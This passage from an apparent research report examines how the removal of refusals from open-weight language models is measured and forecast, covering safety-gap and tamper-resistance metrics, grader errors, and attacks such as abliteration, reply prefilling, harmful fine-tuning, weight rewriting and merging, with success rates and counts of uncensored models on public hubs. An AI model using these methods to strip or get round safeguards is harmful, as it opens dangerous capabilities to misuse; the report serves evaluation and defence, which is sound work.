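The worst score also doesn't measure effort. A model whose safeguards failed on the second trial would get the same score as one whose safeguards lasted until the thirty-ninth. The average over malicious attacks gives some indication of how long an attacker would need to search, since a high average means that most methods work. But to estimate the effort needed to remove the safeguards, testers would have to set a target level of compliance and record the resources they had used when they first reached it.

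### The safety gap

A harmfulness score covers all sorts of requests, many of them about ordinary crime. A developer deciding on a release is more concerned with whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, proposed a measure aimed at such dangers. It compares what a model can usefully contribute to them before and after someone removes its safeguards:

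usable dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

safety gap = usable dangerous capability after removal − usable dangerous capability before removal

Accuracy is a proxy for the model's knowledge, and the compliance rate measures how often it complies with dangerous requests. Suppose a hypothetical model gets 70 percent of technical questions right and complies with 5 percent of dangerous requests. Its usable dangerous capability is 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035. After its safeguards are removed, it gets 68 percent right and complies with 95 percent, which gives 0.68 × 0.95 = 0.646. The safety gap is the difference, 0.611. Usable dangerous capability is more than 18 times as high, even though accuracy fell slightly.

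Ideally, testers would set realistic dangerous tasks and have experts mark the answers. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such test, and publishing one could help attackers, so they measure accuracy and compliance on different questions. For accuracy, they use nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which are related to weapons but generally harmless in themselves. They count the option the model rates as most likely as its answer, which works even if the model would otherwise refuse. For compliance, they use 1,111 openly dangerous questions and an automated grader.

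The tests covered Llama 3 models from 1 to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with model size, from about 55 to about 85 percent. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy but raised compliance from typically under 5 percent to as much as 95 percent. At 95 percent compliance, the smallest model's usable capability would be about 0.52 and the largest model's about 0.81. The safety gap widened with size because the larger models' refusals had been blocking access to more knowledge. The Qwen2.5 family showed the same trend.

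This calculation overstates the danger of models that know little. Each accuracy question has four options, so a model with no knowledge would still get about 25 percent right. At 95 percent compliance, its score for usable dangerous capability would be 0.24. Small differences in score between weak models therefore mean very little.

Multiplying the two rates also assumes that the model does as well on dangerous questions as on harmless ones. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that it may not, in which case the product is too high. Their own results give a reason to doubt the assumption, because fine-tuning typically made answers to open-ended trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse without changing multiple-choice accuracy. Abliteration did not cause this drop, so two tampered models with the same safety gap could differ noticeably in how well they explain things.

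A small safety gap is not necessarily a good sign either. A model published without any refusals has a gap of zero, however much it knows, because there is nothing to remove. The gap measures how much the safeguards were contributing, and it is a poor guide to how dangerous the model is without them. For a release decision, the figure after removal (0.646 in the example) is more useful than the gap.

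### Resistance during an attack

Both of these measures compare two endpoints. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, object that this ignores how long a model holds out. If one model's safeguards last for 400 steps of fine-tuning and another's fail after 50, the first is much more resistant, even if both end up in the same state. They therefore test the model repeatedly during the attack, and at each step t they calculate a tamper resistance score:

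TRS(t) = Safety(t) × Capability(t)

Safety(t) is 1 minus the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, in other words its error rate. Capability(t) is its average accuracy on three general tests. For an attack lasting T steps, the tamper resistance integral is the area under the curve of these scores:

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ TRS(t) dt

The score is the product of safety and capability because a defender needs both at once. A model that was never safe and useful at the same time would get a low score throughout.

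In their experiments an attack lasted 500 steps, with a test every 100. Scores for 11 models ran from 0.145 to 0.358. The printed formula would give totals of roughly 70 to 180 over 500 steps, so the published figures must be averages per step. Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini came first and the TAR version of Llama 3 came last. (TAR's score is 0.145 in the table of results and 0.161 in the text.)

Dahlgren and Muhamed consider an attacker who wants to restore hazardous knowledge that a developer removed, so their safety score measures what a model knows rather than whether it refuses. The score falls as the model answers more biology questions correctly, so a model could refuse every dangerous request and still score badly. The integral also favors models that never knew much, because a model that fine-tuning didn't change would keep its starting score. This may partly explain why Phi-3-Mini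 ranked first, since Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its carefully chosen training data could explain its robustness.

An error rate can be an odd measure of safety, as TAR's results show. Its average safety was 0.917, meaning that it got almost 92 percent of the biosecurity questions wrong, while random guessing among four options would get only 75 percent wrong. TAR was probably failing to give valid answers, which fits what Hossain and colleagues saw on their exam. Its average capability was only 0.144, so it came last by the integral, yet it had the best worst-case score among the defended versions of Llama. The two measures disagree mainly because only the integral accounts for ability that the defence destroyed.

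The ranking is less precise than its three decimal places suggest. Each test used only 100 questions. Changing one training setting moved the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.314 to 0.292. Dahlgren and Muhamed reasonably call that change small compared with the spread across all 11 models, but it is about four times the gap between the undefended Llama 3.1 8B (0.316) and the best defended model (0.321). Testing every 100 steps would also fail to show exactly when a model collapsed if it did so at step 50.

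Of the three measures, the integral comes closest to measuring an attacker's effort, because training steps take time and money. It still doesn't give the effort needed to remove the safeguards, because the attack stops after 500 steps whether or not it has succeeded, and a single average can't show when the safeguards failed.

### When the graders are wrong

Thousands of modified models produce too many answers for people to read, so all large audits of refusal rely on automated graders. Young compared two methods, counting stock refusal phrases and having a language model judge each answer. Young found no consistent bias between them, but their results differed by an average of 7 percentage points per model. Young also cites an earlier study that compared automated graders with human judgements, on a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). Phrase matching scored 0.37,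 the grader Young used scored 0.61, and language models trained for the task scored about 0.81.

Hossain and colleagues scored their models with two versions of the same harmfulness grader. Both versions ranked the models in mostly the same order, but the average score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct under malicious attack was 0.85 with one and 0.76 with the other. If a developer had promised not to publish any model scoring above 0.8, the first score would have ruled out publication and the second would not.

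*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated graders with human labels for 6,642 answers from four open-weight models, most of them produced by prompts designed to get past refusals. On average, the graders did only slightly better than chance. A version of the StrongREJECT grader had flagged all 6,642 answers as harmful, but by the paper's counts, people judged only 1,437 of them harmful. (The percentages printed beside the paper's counts appear to be swapped.) Combining several graders didn't solve the problem, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

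These results probably overstate the grading errors in an audit of tampering. The models were unmodified, and some of the prompts produced garbled text that is hard to judge. One attack made up to 10,000 attempts per request and kept the output a grader scored highest, which tends to select outputs the grader misjudged. A fine-tuned model usually answers directly, as the tampered Llama-3-8B-Instruct did in all ten answers that Hossain and colleagues read.

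Still, an audit that keeps the highest score from 40 trials has some of the same weakness, because it favours any version whose answers the grader happens to score too high. People could check this cheaply by labelling a sample of answers from the winning version. The sample should include answers that the grader passed as harmless, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* examined only answers flagged as harmful and so can't show how many harmful answers a grader misses.

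### Answering and answering correctly

Grading compliance, even perfectly, doesn't measure whether the answers work. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) tested this with a task whose results can be checked. They asked coding models to add a particular security flaw to safe programs, which would make the programs useful for training software to detect such flaws. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, always refused, while the smallest, with 3 billion, almost never did.

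After abliteration, refusals were at or near zero for every model size. Judged by compliance rate alone, the 14-billion-parameter and 3-billion-parameter models would look equally dangerous, but the larger one succeeded in 88 to 97 percent of cases and the smaller one in only 25 to 48 percent. Abliteration helped the attacker a great deal with the larger model. It added almost nothing with the smaller one, which had already complied before abliteration but lacked the ability to do the tasks reliably.

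For many dangerous subjects, testers can't check the answers so easily. A grader may find a recipe specific and convincing without knowing that it would fail. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by training models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics. They then bypassed the new refusals and measured accuracy on the questions that the model answered:

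accuracy loss = (original accuracy − accuracy after the bypass) ÷ original accuracy

Some prompts got past the refusals nearly every time but cut accuracy by as much as 92 percent, while fine-tuning largely preserved accuracy. How often a bypass worked gave little indication of how much it reduced accuracy, so testers can't infer one from the other.

Nikolić and colleagues found that larger models lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones. That has changed as models have improved, and *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that more capable models consistently lose less. Nikolić and colleagues' fine-tuning result also seems to conflict with the poorer trivia answers that Dombrowski and colleagues saw. The training examples may explain the difference. Nikolić and colleagues fine-tuned on correct answers in the subject they tested, and an attacker with poor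 examples might end up with a less accurate model.

Undoing a refusal to do arithmetic is also only a stand-in for undoing a refusal to help with weapons. To see directly how much dangerous ability remains after the safeguards are removed, testers need to compare the altered model with a version that never learned to refuse. Developers usually have such a version because they add most refusal training late, but outsiders seldom do. Nikolić and colleagues ask developers to give researchers access to it.

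## Do tests before release predict the cost after release?

Tests before release can show that a model's refusals will be cheap to remove, but they are much worse at showing that removal will be expensive. If testers remove the refusals for $500, anyone with the same skill and equipment can do it for $500 or less once the weights are public. If the testers spend $500 and fail, removal might cost $600 or $5 million, or it might cost $5 with a method they didn't try.

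A developer who wants to publish a capable model would most like to rely on a failed attack, so it matters how much a failure is worth as evidence. (Official tests that leave a model's refusals in place don't provide even that, because nobody has tried to remove anything.)

### What 40 failures are worth

Suppose testers make 40 attempts to remove a model's refusals, the number of search trials that Hossain and colleagues gave each fine-tuning attack on each model, and all 40 fail. Suppose also that every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The probability that all 40 fail is (1 − p)⁴⁰. The highest value of p that would still produce 40 failures at least 5 percent of the time comes from:

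(1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072

The testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the chance of success is no more than about 7.2 percent per attempt. If it is that high, someone who makes 100 similar attempts after release will succeed at least once with probability:

1 − (1 − 0.072)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.999

A popular model will attract 100 attempts easily.

The 7.2 percent is the highest success rate that fits the results reasonably well, and the true rate could be zero. If testers had considered every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start, the 40 failures would imply a 71 percent chance of at least one success in 100 more attempts. That is lower than 99.9 percent but still far too high to call the safeguards durable. To bring the worst-case chance below 5 percent, the testers would need about 5,840 failures in a row, nearly as many trials as Hossain and colleagues ran on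 all 21 of their models.

Failed attempts do set a lower bound on the average cost of repeating the same approach. At a success rate of 7.2 percent, an attacker needs about 14 attempts on average, roughly a third of the 40 the testers paid for. The fraction stays close to a third however many attempts the testers make. If they spent $30,000 without success, the developer could say with 95 percent confidence that the same approach would cost other people at least about $10,000 on average. To support a claim of $1 million, the testers would have to spend about $3 million without success, and the claim would still cover only the approach they used.

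### Failures with a common cause

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. In practice, testers tend to run all their attempts with the same software, examples and few methods, so one mistake can make every attempt fail. The 40 failures then count as only one, and after one failure the same calculation gives an upper limit of 95 percent on the success rate.

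Attackers' attempts aren't independent either. If 100 people run the same program on the same model, most of them will get the same result, so their combined chance of success is lower than calculated. But attackers also learn from their own and other people's failures, and they can study how a defence works before they choose a method. The testers' failures are weak evidence that these attempts will fail.

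In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) found both problems when they re-examined two defences that had seemed to work. RepNoise's developers had reported that a defended model still refused more than 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR's developers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, and reported that the model withstood up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning in tests with 28 attacks.

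Qi and colleagues first repeated some of the original attacks on the published models, using the original software. They ran each attack five times, changing only the random element, such as the order of the training examples. At two of the attack settings for RepNoise, the most harmful of the five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. TAR's model scored about 25 percent on a biosecurity test before the attacks, no better than guessing. In the original tests, two of the three attacks left the score there and the third raised it to about 45 percent. In the repeats, each of the three attacks raised it above 60 percent at least once, close to the model's score before its developers removed the biosecurity knowledge.

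The original figures fell within the range of the repeats, so nobody had misreported anything. RepNoise's original software had left out the random element, so forty repeats of the same attack would all have given the same result.

The attacks also succeeded more consistently when the team replaced the original developers' training software with a widely used alternative. With a minor change of settings, an attack on TAR that had sometimes failed worked reliably. Qi and colleagues traced TAR's apparent resistance to an instability in the first steps of fine-tuning, which probably caused many of the reported attack failures. TAR's developers had already reported that one common form of fine-tuning largely broke the defence, though they didn't stress this when they described how durable it was.

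One of the changes involved no attack. An early version of TAR scored about 25 percent when testers put the questions in the usual exam format. It scored more than 45 percent when they put the same questions in the model's chat format and read its full answers, so the model still had the knowledge. A later version did not have this fault, but it often gave garbled answers to harmless questions, such as what microbiology is. It also answered more harmful requests of other kinds than the original model did (32 percent against 22 percent on one test set), which an auditor who checked only hazardous biology would have missed.

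Models without these defences show the same sensitivity. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found surprisingly large differences in safety results after seemingly trivial changes to ordinary fine-tuning. Newer defences have fared no better than RepNoise and TAR. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *One Step to the Side*, surveyed 15 defences and tested six, and all six failed once the attack took account of how such defences work. According to a review by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find that the best last several hundred.

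Qi and colleagues suggest that developers make narrower claims, similar to the ratings given to safes. The TL-15 rating, for example, certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A developer could likewise state which removal methods the testers used, how much they spent and what happened. But the comparison makes the model's safeguards look stronger than they are, because a burglar has limited time before someone comes, while a person with a copy of the weights can restore it after each failure and try again.

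### Attacks the defenders had not tried

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found a weakness that repeating the same attack more often would not have exposed. They tested TAR and a second defence, SEAM, which is meant to make a model useless if anyone fine-tunes it for harm. Both defences were designed against fine-tuning, so Kuo and colleagues instead used abliteration and wrote the opening of the model's reply for it. Most of the defended models had complied with fewer than 10 percent of harmful requests. After abliteration, compliance rose to between 16 and 96 percent, depending on the model and the test set.

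The table gives compliance rates before and after abliteration for versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three sets of harmful requests.

| Version | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 13% to 85% | 5% to 97% | 7% to 97% |
| SEAM | 2% to 73% | 0% to 96% | 1% to 93% |
| TAR | 5% to 26% | 4% to 62% | 29% to 33% |

Before the attack, SEAM looked like the safest of the three. Afterwards it was nearly as compliant as the undefended model, so its original refusal rate was a poor predictor of its resistance to tampering. TAR resisted the attack better, although this defence too had removed much of the model's general ability. The TAR figures are also uncertain, because Kuo and colleagues report 33 percent on HarmBench in the table but 77 percent for what should be the same measurement in a separate analysis of how the number of attempts affected the results.

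These rates are generous because Kuo and colleagues made up to 96 altered versions of each model and counted a request as answered if any version answered it harmfully. They also estimated an attacker's success with fewer versions, which provides a rare check of the independence assumption against real attempts. A single randomly chosen version of the SEAM model answered 4 percent of the BeaverTails requests. If the attempts had been independent, 20 versions would have answered about 56 percent of the requests and all 96 about 98 percent. They actually answered 39 and 73 percent.

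Repeated random attempts therefore succeeded less often than the simple calculation predicts, but choosing a version after a short trial worked far better. Kuo and colleagues first found the version that worked best on a separate sample of requests. That version answered 58 percent of the BeaverTails requests, and on AdvBench the same step raised the success rate of a single attempt from 4 to 84 percent. Someone who tried one random version and saw it fail would have badly underestimated what an attacker could do with such a trial.

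*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, supports the same conclusion with different models. It covered the small model Qwen3.5-9B, which its developers had made safer during its original training, and a small Llama model with a self-destructive defence. Combining hostile instructions with a pre-written opening substantially increased harmful answers, as did suppressing the refusal signal, even where a safeguard was meant to withstand harmful fine-tuning. The study recommends that developers test attacks through prompts, internal signals and weights before release.

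Model merging would be a fourth test, but neither Hossain and colleagues nor Dahlgren and Muhamed included it. A practical reason is that merging refusals away takes a second, compatible model that lacks them, and for a new design there may be no such model outside the developer until after release. Once someone publishes a copy with the refusals removed, other people can merge it with any compatible model at almost no cost. Testers could make such a copy themselves, but a test that uses only the models available before release will tend to miss this method.

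### Predicting prompt attacks from tampering

Some predictions about unseen attacks do work. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether tampering with a model reveals how well it would withstand prompts that testers haven't seen. They took 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had been trained to forget hazardous biology, a process called unlearning, and tried to bring the knowledge back with five prompt attacks and six kinds of tampering.

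Fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute also supplied a private attack, hidden from the team members working on the defences, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Testers can therefore use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of how much an unknown prompt might recover. Milder tampering, including fine-tuning on harmless text, also roughly indicated which models were more vulnerable to prompts. In one comparison, the correlation between predicted and actual results for the worst prompt attack (where 1 is perfect) was 0.77 when the prediction was based only on other prompt attacks, and 0.83 when it could also use tampering results.

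All 65 models came from the same original model, and nearly all were snapshots from eight unlearning runs, so some must have been very similar. Che and colleagues repeated the exercise with refusals instead of unlearned knowledge, but on only nine models. Fine-tuning still tended to work better than the prompt attacks, but they found no clear evidence that models more vulnerable to one were reliably more vulnerable to the other.

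Predicting how much effort it will take to remove the safeguards is a different and harder problem. Che and colleagues fixed the effort in advance, as most tests of tamper resistance do, so their results don't show how much is needed. They also used a strong kind of attack to predict a weaker one. Anyone who downloads the weights can use the strong kind, and an auditor needs to know what strangers will achieve with it given more time and better methods. There is no stronger attack that could provide a cautious estimate of this. The harmful fine-tuning attacks in the study also differed considerably from one another, which suggests that one may poorly predict another.

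In the study, fine-tuning reversed every unlearning method that left the model useful, in each case within 16 steps. For six of the eight methods, a single step restored more than 25 percentage points on the biology test. A developer who saw such quick recovery before release could safely predict that removing the safeguard would take little compute.

### Smaller models, earlier versions and internal measurements

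A developer would save time and money if it could forecast the result for a finished model by testing something else.

The obvious stand-in for a large model is a smaller one from the same family. Size is a reasonable guide to the computing needed for one attempt, since Volkov's fine-tuning times rose roughly in proportion to it. It is a much worse guide to how many attempts an attacker will need or how well the safeguards will hold. Dahlgren and Muhamed found no apparent relation between size and tamper resistance in their 11 models. Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.334 on their measure, ahead of both the 0.6-billion version (0.277) and the 4-billion version (0.284). Hossain and colleagues found that a few larger models were about as easy to tamper with as smaller ones, so a small model may be a fair guide when neither it nor the larger model has any real resistance.

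Testing a defence on a small model can make it look more effective than it is on a larger one. Kuo and colleagues applied the SEAM defence to Llama models of three sizes. After abliteration, compliance on BeaverTails was 38 percent with 1 billion parameters, 41 percent with 3 billion and 73 percent with 8 billion, so a test of only the smallest model would have predicted about half the compliance found in the largest. Larger models also got more attempts, which may account for part of the difference. When the attack was to write the opening of the reply, compliance was 14, 20 and 6 percent, so no simple correction for size would work for every attack.

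Early checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training, have the advantage of coming from the same model the developer plans to publish. None of these studies directly tests how well checkpoints work as forecasts, but *LoX* (2025) provides some indirect evidence. It compared models with different amounts of safety training. After later fine-tuning on harmless material, attacks succeeded 33 percent of the time on the model with the least safety training and 15 percent on the one with the most. If checkpoints behave the same way, an early one will look more vulnerable than the finished model, so the test would err on the side of caution. However, harmless fine-tuning is a weak test because it damages safeguards only by accident, and the difference could vanish against someone who deliberately tries to remove the refusals. Che and colleagues published eight checkpoints from each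 unlearning run, so other researchers could check whether the early ones rank the methods in the same order as the late ones.

Measurements of a model's internals aim to forecast the result of an attack without running one. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, devised one for unlearning. It checks whether the weights that unlearning changed mattered more for the material to be forgotten or for everything else the model knew. Across 30 unlearned models with 1 or 3 billion parameters, the score had a correlation of −0.78 with how much knowledge a later attack recovered. A high score predicts little recovery, so −1 would be a perfect ranking and 0 would be useless. Measuring how far the weights had moved gave a correlation of −0.36.

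That result is promising, but a developer can't tell from a ranking whether removal will cost $100 or $100,000. The measure is also better at distinguishing unlearning methods that change selected weights from those that change nearly all of them than at ranking methods within the second group. A developer choosing between two methods in that group might learn little from it. Nobody has shown that the measure works for refusals.

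In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of Qwen1.5 models at three sizes, up to 7 billion parameters. One model in each pair received only safety training, while the other received harmful training first and then the same safety training. Both then answered almost no harmful requests, so an ordinary refusal test couldn't tell them apart. When both received the same further harmful training, compliance initially rose faster in the models that had received harmful training before.

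A probe that translates a model's internal states into words had already detected a difference. It counts how many of the 20 most prominent words relate to harmful aims or methods. Models with the harmful past had more of these on average at every model size, though the largest average difference was only about 0.1 words out of 20. The results show that two models with the same compliance rate before tampering can respond differently to it, and that some of the reason may be detectable in their internal states. They don't show that the probe could predict how quickly an unfamiliar model would lose its refusals, because the researchers knew which model in each pair had the harmful past.

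Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, proved a limit on how far one kind of internal measurement can go. It is tempting to assume that the less harmful information a model contains, the longer an attacker will need to restore the harmful ability. But it is possible to rewrite a model's weights so that all its outputs stay the same while fine-tuning works faster or slower. The rewriting doesn't change the amount of information, so any guarantee based on that amount must hold for the fastest version too:

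guaranteed recovery time ≤ shortest recovery time among all equivalent versions

To show how short that time can be, they built a simple model that contained no information about the target task but learned it in one step.

Rosati and colleagues also tested the idea on two real 6.9-billion-parameter models from the Deep Ignorance project. The developers had filtered dangerous biology out of the training data for one of them, and it had seemed to resist attempts to teach it the subject. After a fixed amount of fine-tuning, the filtered model answered 58.5 percent of the training questions correctly, against 68.9 percent for the unfiltered one. When the researchers first rewrote the filtered model in a way that took little compute and left its behaviour unchanged, it reached 69.3 percent. On questions that weren't part of the training, the rewriting narrowed the gap from about 15 points to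 6. Rewriting the unfiltered model could make it look slightly more resistant than the filtered one.

Each result averages only three runs, and individual runs differed by several points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The larger ones are still a problem for an auditor, because two forms of a model can behave identically on every test question and yet take different amounts of time to tamper with. An attacker can choose the quicker form before starting, so a test of the weights exactly as published may measure resistance that the attacker can remove.

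### A study that would settle the question

Auditors could directly test whether audits predict how much effort it takes to remove a model's safeguards by recording a forecast before release and comparing it with what happens afterwards, starting with the first modified version that lacks the refusals. None of the studies described here does this, and possibly nobody has.

Such a study would first need a precise definition of removal. It might require a derivative to answer at least 90 percent of a fresh set of harmful requests, with a utility loss of no more than 10 percent. Before each release, the auditors would then forecast:

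- the money, computing and skilled labour that an outside team would need to reach that standard, each as a range with a 90 percent chance of containing the true figure
- the probability that a public derivative would reach it within a day, a month and six months

A third party should hold the forecasts until the study is over, because a published forecast could attract attackers or discourage them.

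After release, the researchers would watch public hubs for derivatives. There may be too many to test them all, so they would need a way to pick out likely candidates, and would then run the full compliance and ability tests on each one. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) describes a method for finding candidates that combines two internal signals. It was tested on 273 models, including abliterated copies from four families and harmless fine-tuned and merged models. When an abliterated model was compared with a harmless one, the abliterated model scored higher about 95 percent of the time. An owner who knows about the method can train a model to evade it, so the researchers should also test a random sample of the derivatives it doesn't flag.

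The date of the first derivative alone would be a poor measure of cost. An unpopular model could keep its refusals for months because nobody tried to remove them, while a group willing to spend heavily might remove a famous model's refusals within hours. Uploaders also seldom publish what they spent. So the study should also pay several outside teams to attack each model from the day of release, without help from the auditors, and have them log all their hours and computing, including failed attempts. If a team used up a $20,000 budget without success, the researchers would record its cost as more than $20,000, because leaving that team out would make removal look cheaper than it was.

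The forecasts would have to be more accurate than simple prediction rules. Nearly every model tested thoroughly has lost its safeguards, so an auditor could be right almost every time by predicting that the next one will too. A fairer comparison would be with a rule that takes the cost of removing safeguards from the developer's previous model and adjusts it for the difference in size. If an expensive audit predicted costs no better than that rule, it would still show what the model could do without its safeguards, but developers would have no reason to trust its cost estimate.

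About 30 models would be enough to detect serious overconfidence, if their results were reasonably independent. If the 90 percent ranges were accurate, the true cost should fall outside them for about three of the 30 models, and seven or more misses would happen only about 3 percent of the time. If the ranges captured the true cost only 70 percent of the time, seven or more misses would happen about 84 percent of the time. Models from the same family may share weaknesses, so the sample should include models from many developers. It should also include some models with defences against tampering, because without them the costs might all be so low that there would be little to predict.

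A cheaper first step would be to use models that are already public. Auditors would test each one using only the methods known on its release date, forecast the cost of removing its safeguards, and compare that forecast with the derivatives that later appeared. Accurate forecasts wouldn't prove much, because auditors would find it hard to forget which methods had later worked. Inaccurate forecasts would be more informative, because auditors who can't predict the cost with hindsight are unlikely to do so without it.

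## What do modified models on public hubs show?

People have already removed the refusals from thousands of open-weight models and posted the results online. These derivative models, modified copies shared by someone other than the developer, are the closest available record of what happens after a release. They show that removal is routine and that most people who use a model without refusals did not have to remove them themselves. It is much harder to learn from these models how much the removal cost or how long it took.

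### Finding the modified copies

Nearly all the evidence comes from Hugging Face, which counted more than 2 million public models on its site in *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026). Researchers can't run them all, so they rely mostly on what uploaders write about them.

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched for repositories (pages that usually hold one model each) whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored" or "abliterated". By September 2025 there were 8,608 such repositories, from 1,303 accounts. Another search term, "roleplay", describes a use rather than a modification, so some of these models may still refuse everything the original models refuse.

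A word search also misses models whose uploaders don't advertise what they did. To find these, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, linked each model to the models and training data that went into it, whether by fine-tuning, merging, abliteration or compression (storing the weights less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller computer). They then trained a classifier on 1,218 models known to lack safeguards and 1,218 known to have them. Its predictions depend partly on a model's relatives. For example, a model made by fine-tuning a refusal-free parent on toxic text probably has no refusals either, even if its description doesn't mention this.

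On models whose status was already known, the classifier was right 99 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for a word search. It picked out 11,598 of the 17,104 models that Lin and colleagues had collected. But about three quarters of those were compressed copies, so people removed a model's refusals far fewer than 11,598 times.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 models that people uploaded between January 2024 and early March 2026 after deliberately removing their safeguards. It separately counts 8,164 compressed copies of such models. The search produced 17,727 candidates, and a language model rejected 30 percent of them as false hits, but nobody checked its decisions against human judgement.

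*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article by Stokel-Walker (2026) for the news site Transformer, reports that the hub held more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or similar in July 2026. This latest figure is lower, but it covers only models with particular tags, so it probably doesn't mean that the number of modified models had fallen.

### Whether the labels are true

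An uploader can call a model uncensored without having changed much. Several teams have therefore tested small samples.

Sokhansanj sent 50 harmful requests to 20 modified models and 5 unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0 percent of the requests and the unmodified ones with 19.2 percent, where partial answers count as compliance. An earlier preprint gave 74.1 percent for the modified models, and 10a Labs quotes that figure. One unmodified model, a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, complied with 39 percent of the requests, and without it the unmodified average would be about 14 percent. The grading looks sound, because in a sample of 300 answers the automated grader and Sokhansanj agreed 99.7 percent of the time on whether the model had complied.

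The sample is less representative than it appears, because 18 of the 20 modified models had "abliterated" or "uncensored" in their names. The test shows that those two labels are usually accurate, but it shows little about the repositories found through the word "roleplay".

In July 2026, the organisation Tech Against Terrorism ran a benchmark of terrorist misuse on 27 models. Two were modified copies from public hubs, and they had almost no safeguards, complying with 89 and 100 percent of requests. Each request was a single question, with no follow-up or attempt to get around a refusal, and the testers covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on their list. The unmodified models also had weak safeguards. Across all 27 models, about a third of the nearly 2,500 answers gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would find, and changing only the stated reason for a request, from causing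 harm to doing research, raised compliance from 17 to 42 percent.

| Test | Modified copies tested | Requests | Compliance, modified | Compliance, unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | 20 | 50 | 80% | 19% |
| Lin and colleagues | 84 | 55 | 69% | 23% |
| Young | 8 | 972 | 94% | 20% |
| Tech Against Terrorism | 2 | 26 kinds of misuse | 89% and 100% | Not given separately |

The rates aren't strictly comparable. Lin and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of 227 stock phrases, so a model that added a warning and then helped would look safer than it was. Their 84 models also included some whose refusals nobody had removed. Still, the modified copies complied far more often in every test, and a copy labelled "abliterated" has very likely had its refusals removed.

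A model labelled as abliterated may differ from the original in other ways too. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared two original models with abliterated copies from one uploader. One copy came with altered settings that put stray characters around the tester's instructions before the model read them. A tester who hadn't noticed would have blamed any resulting odd behaviour on the removal of refusals. Researchers who use public copies to check an audit's forecast of utility loss therefore have to check these settings as well as the weights.

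### How a merged model loses its refusals

Someone who merges two models may not intend to remove anything. Suppose both models started from the same weights, W. Safety training changed the first by an amount s. The second has no refusals, and training in some useful skill changed it by k. An equal merge is the average of the two:

½(W + s) + ½(W + k) = W + ½s + ½k

The merged model keeps only half of the change that taught the first model to refuse, which may be too little for it to refuse reliably. The formula can't predict how often the merged model will comply, because behaviour doesn't change in proportion to the weights and because many merges use unequal shares or more complicated arithmetic.

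Lin and colleagues tested 12 merged models and the parent models that were combined to make them. On average, the merged models complied with 65.8 percent of harmful requests, about the same as the parents' 62.5 percent. In one case, parents that complied with 85 and 47 percent of requests produced a model that complied with 58 percent. But a merged model's compliance rate doesn't have to lie between those of its parents. The most compliant of Sokhansanj's 20 modified models was a merge, and it refused less than the only one of its parents that was also tested.

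Researchers have also used merging to restore safety that a model had lost in fine-tuning, according to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* argues that merging a chat model with its base version weakens the safety training but gives people nothing more dangerous than they already had, because the base version is public and has no safety training. This is reasonable where the developer has published the base version, but a base model is awkward to use because it hasn't learned to follow instructions. A merged model could keep the chat model's convenience but few of its refusals. The argument also doesn't cover merges with a model that someone has trained to be harmful.

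So far, merging accounts for a small share of modified models. It produced 744 of the 11,598 models that Lin and colleagues found, and 547 of the 12,360 repositories that 10a Labs linked to the removal of safeguards. Far more copies come from people who compress a modified model and repost it.

### One person pays and the rest download

Removal has to succeed only once. In an invented example, someone spends $1,200 on removing a model's refusals and posts the result, which then gets 200,000 downloads. The cost per download is:

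$1,200 ÷ 200,000 = $0.006, or 0.6 cents

At the $4,400 that Vonk gave for GLM-5.3, the average cost per download would be 2.2 cents. Later downloaders don't pay even that, because the person who removed the refusals has already paid. If a developer made removal a hundred times as expensive, the average in the example would rise to 60 cents, but downloaders still wouldn't pay it. The extra cost would matter only if it stopped everyone who might otherwise have made and shared the first copy.

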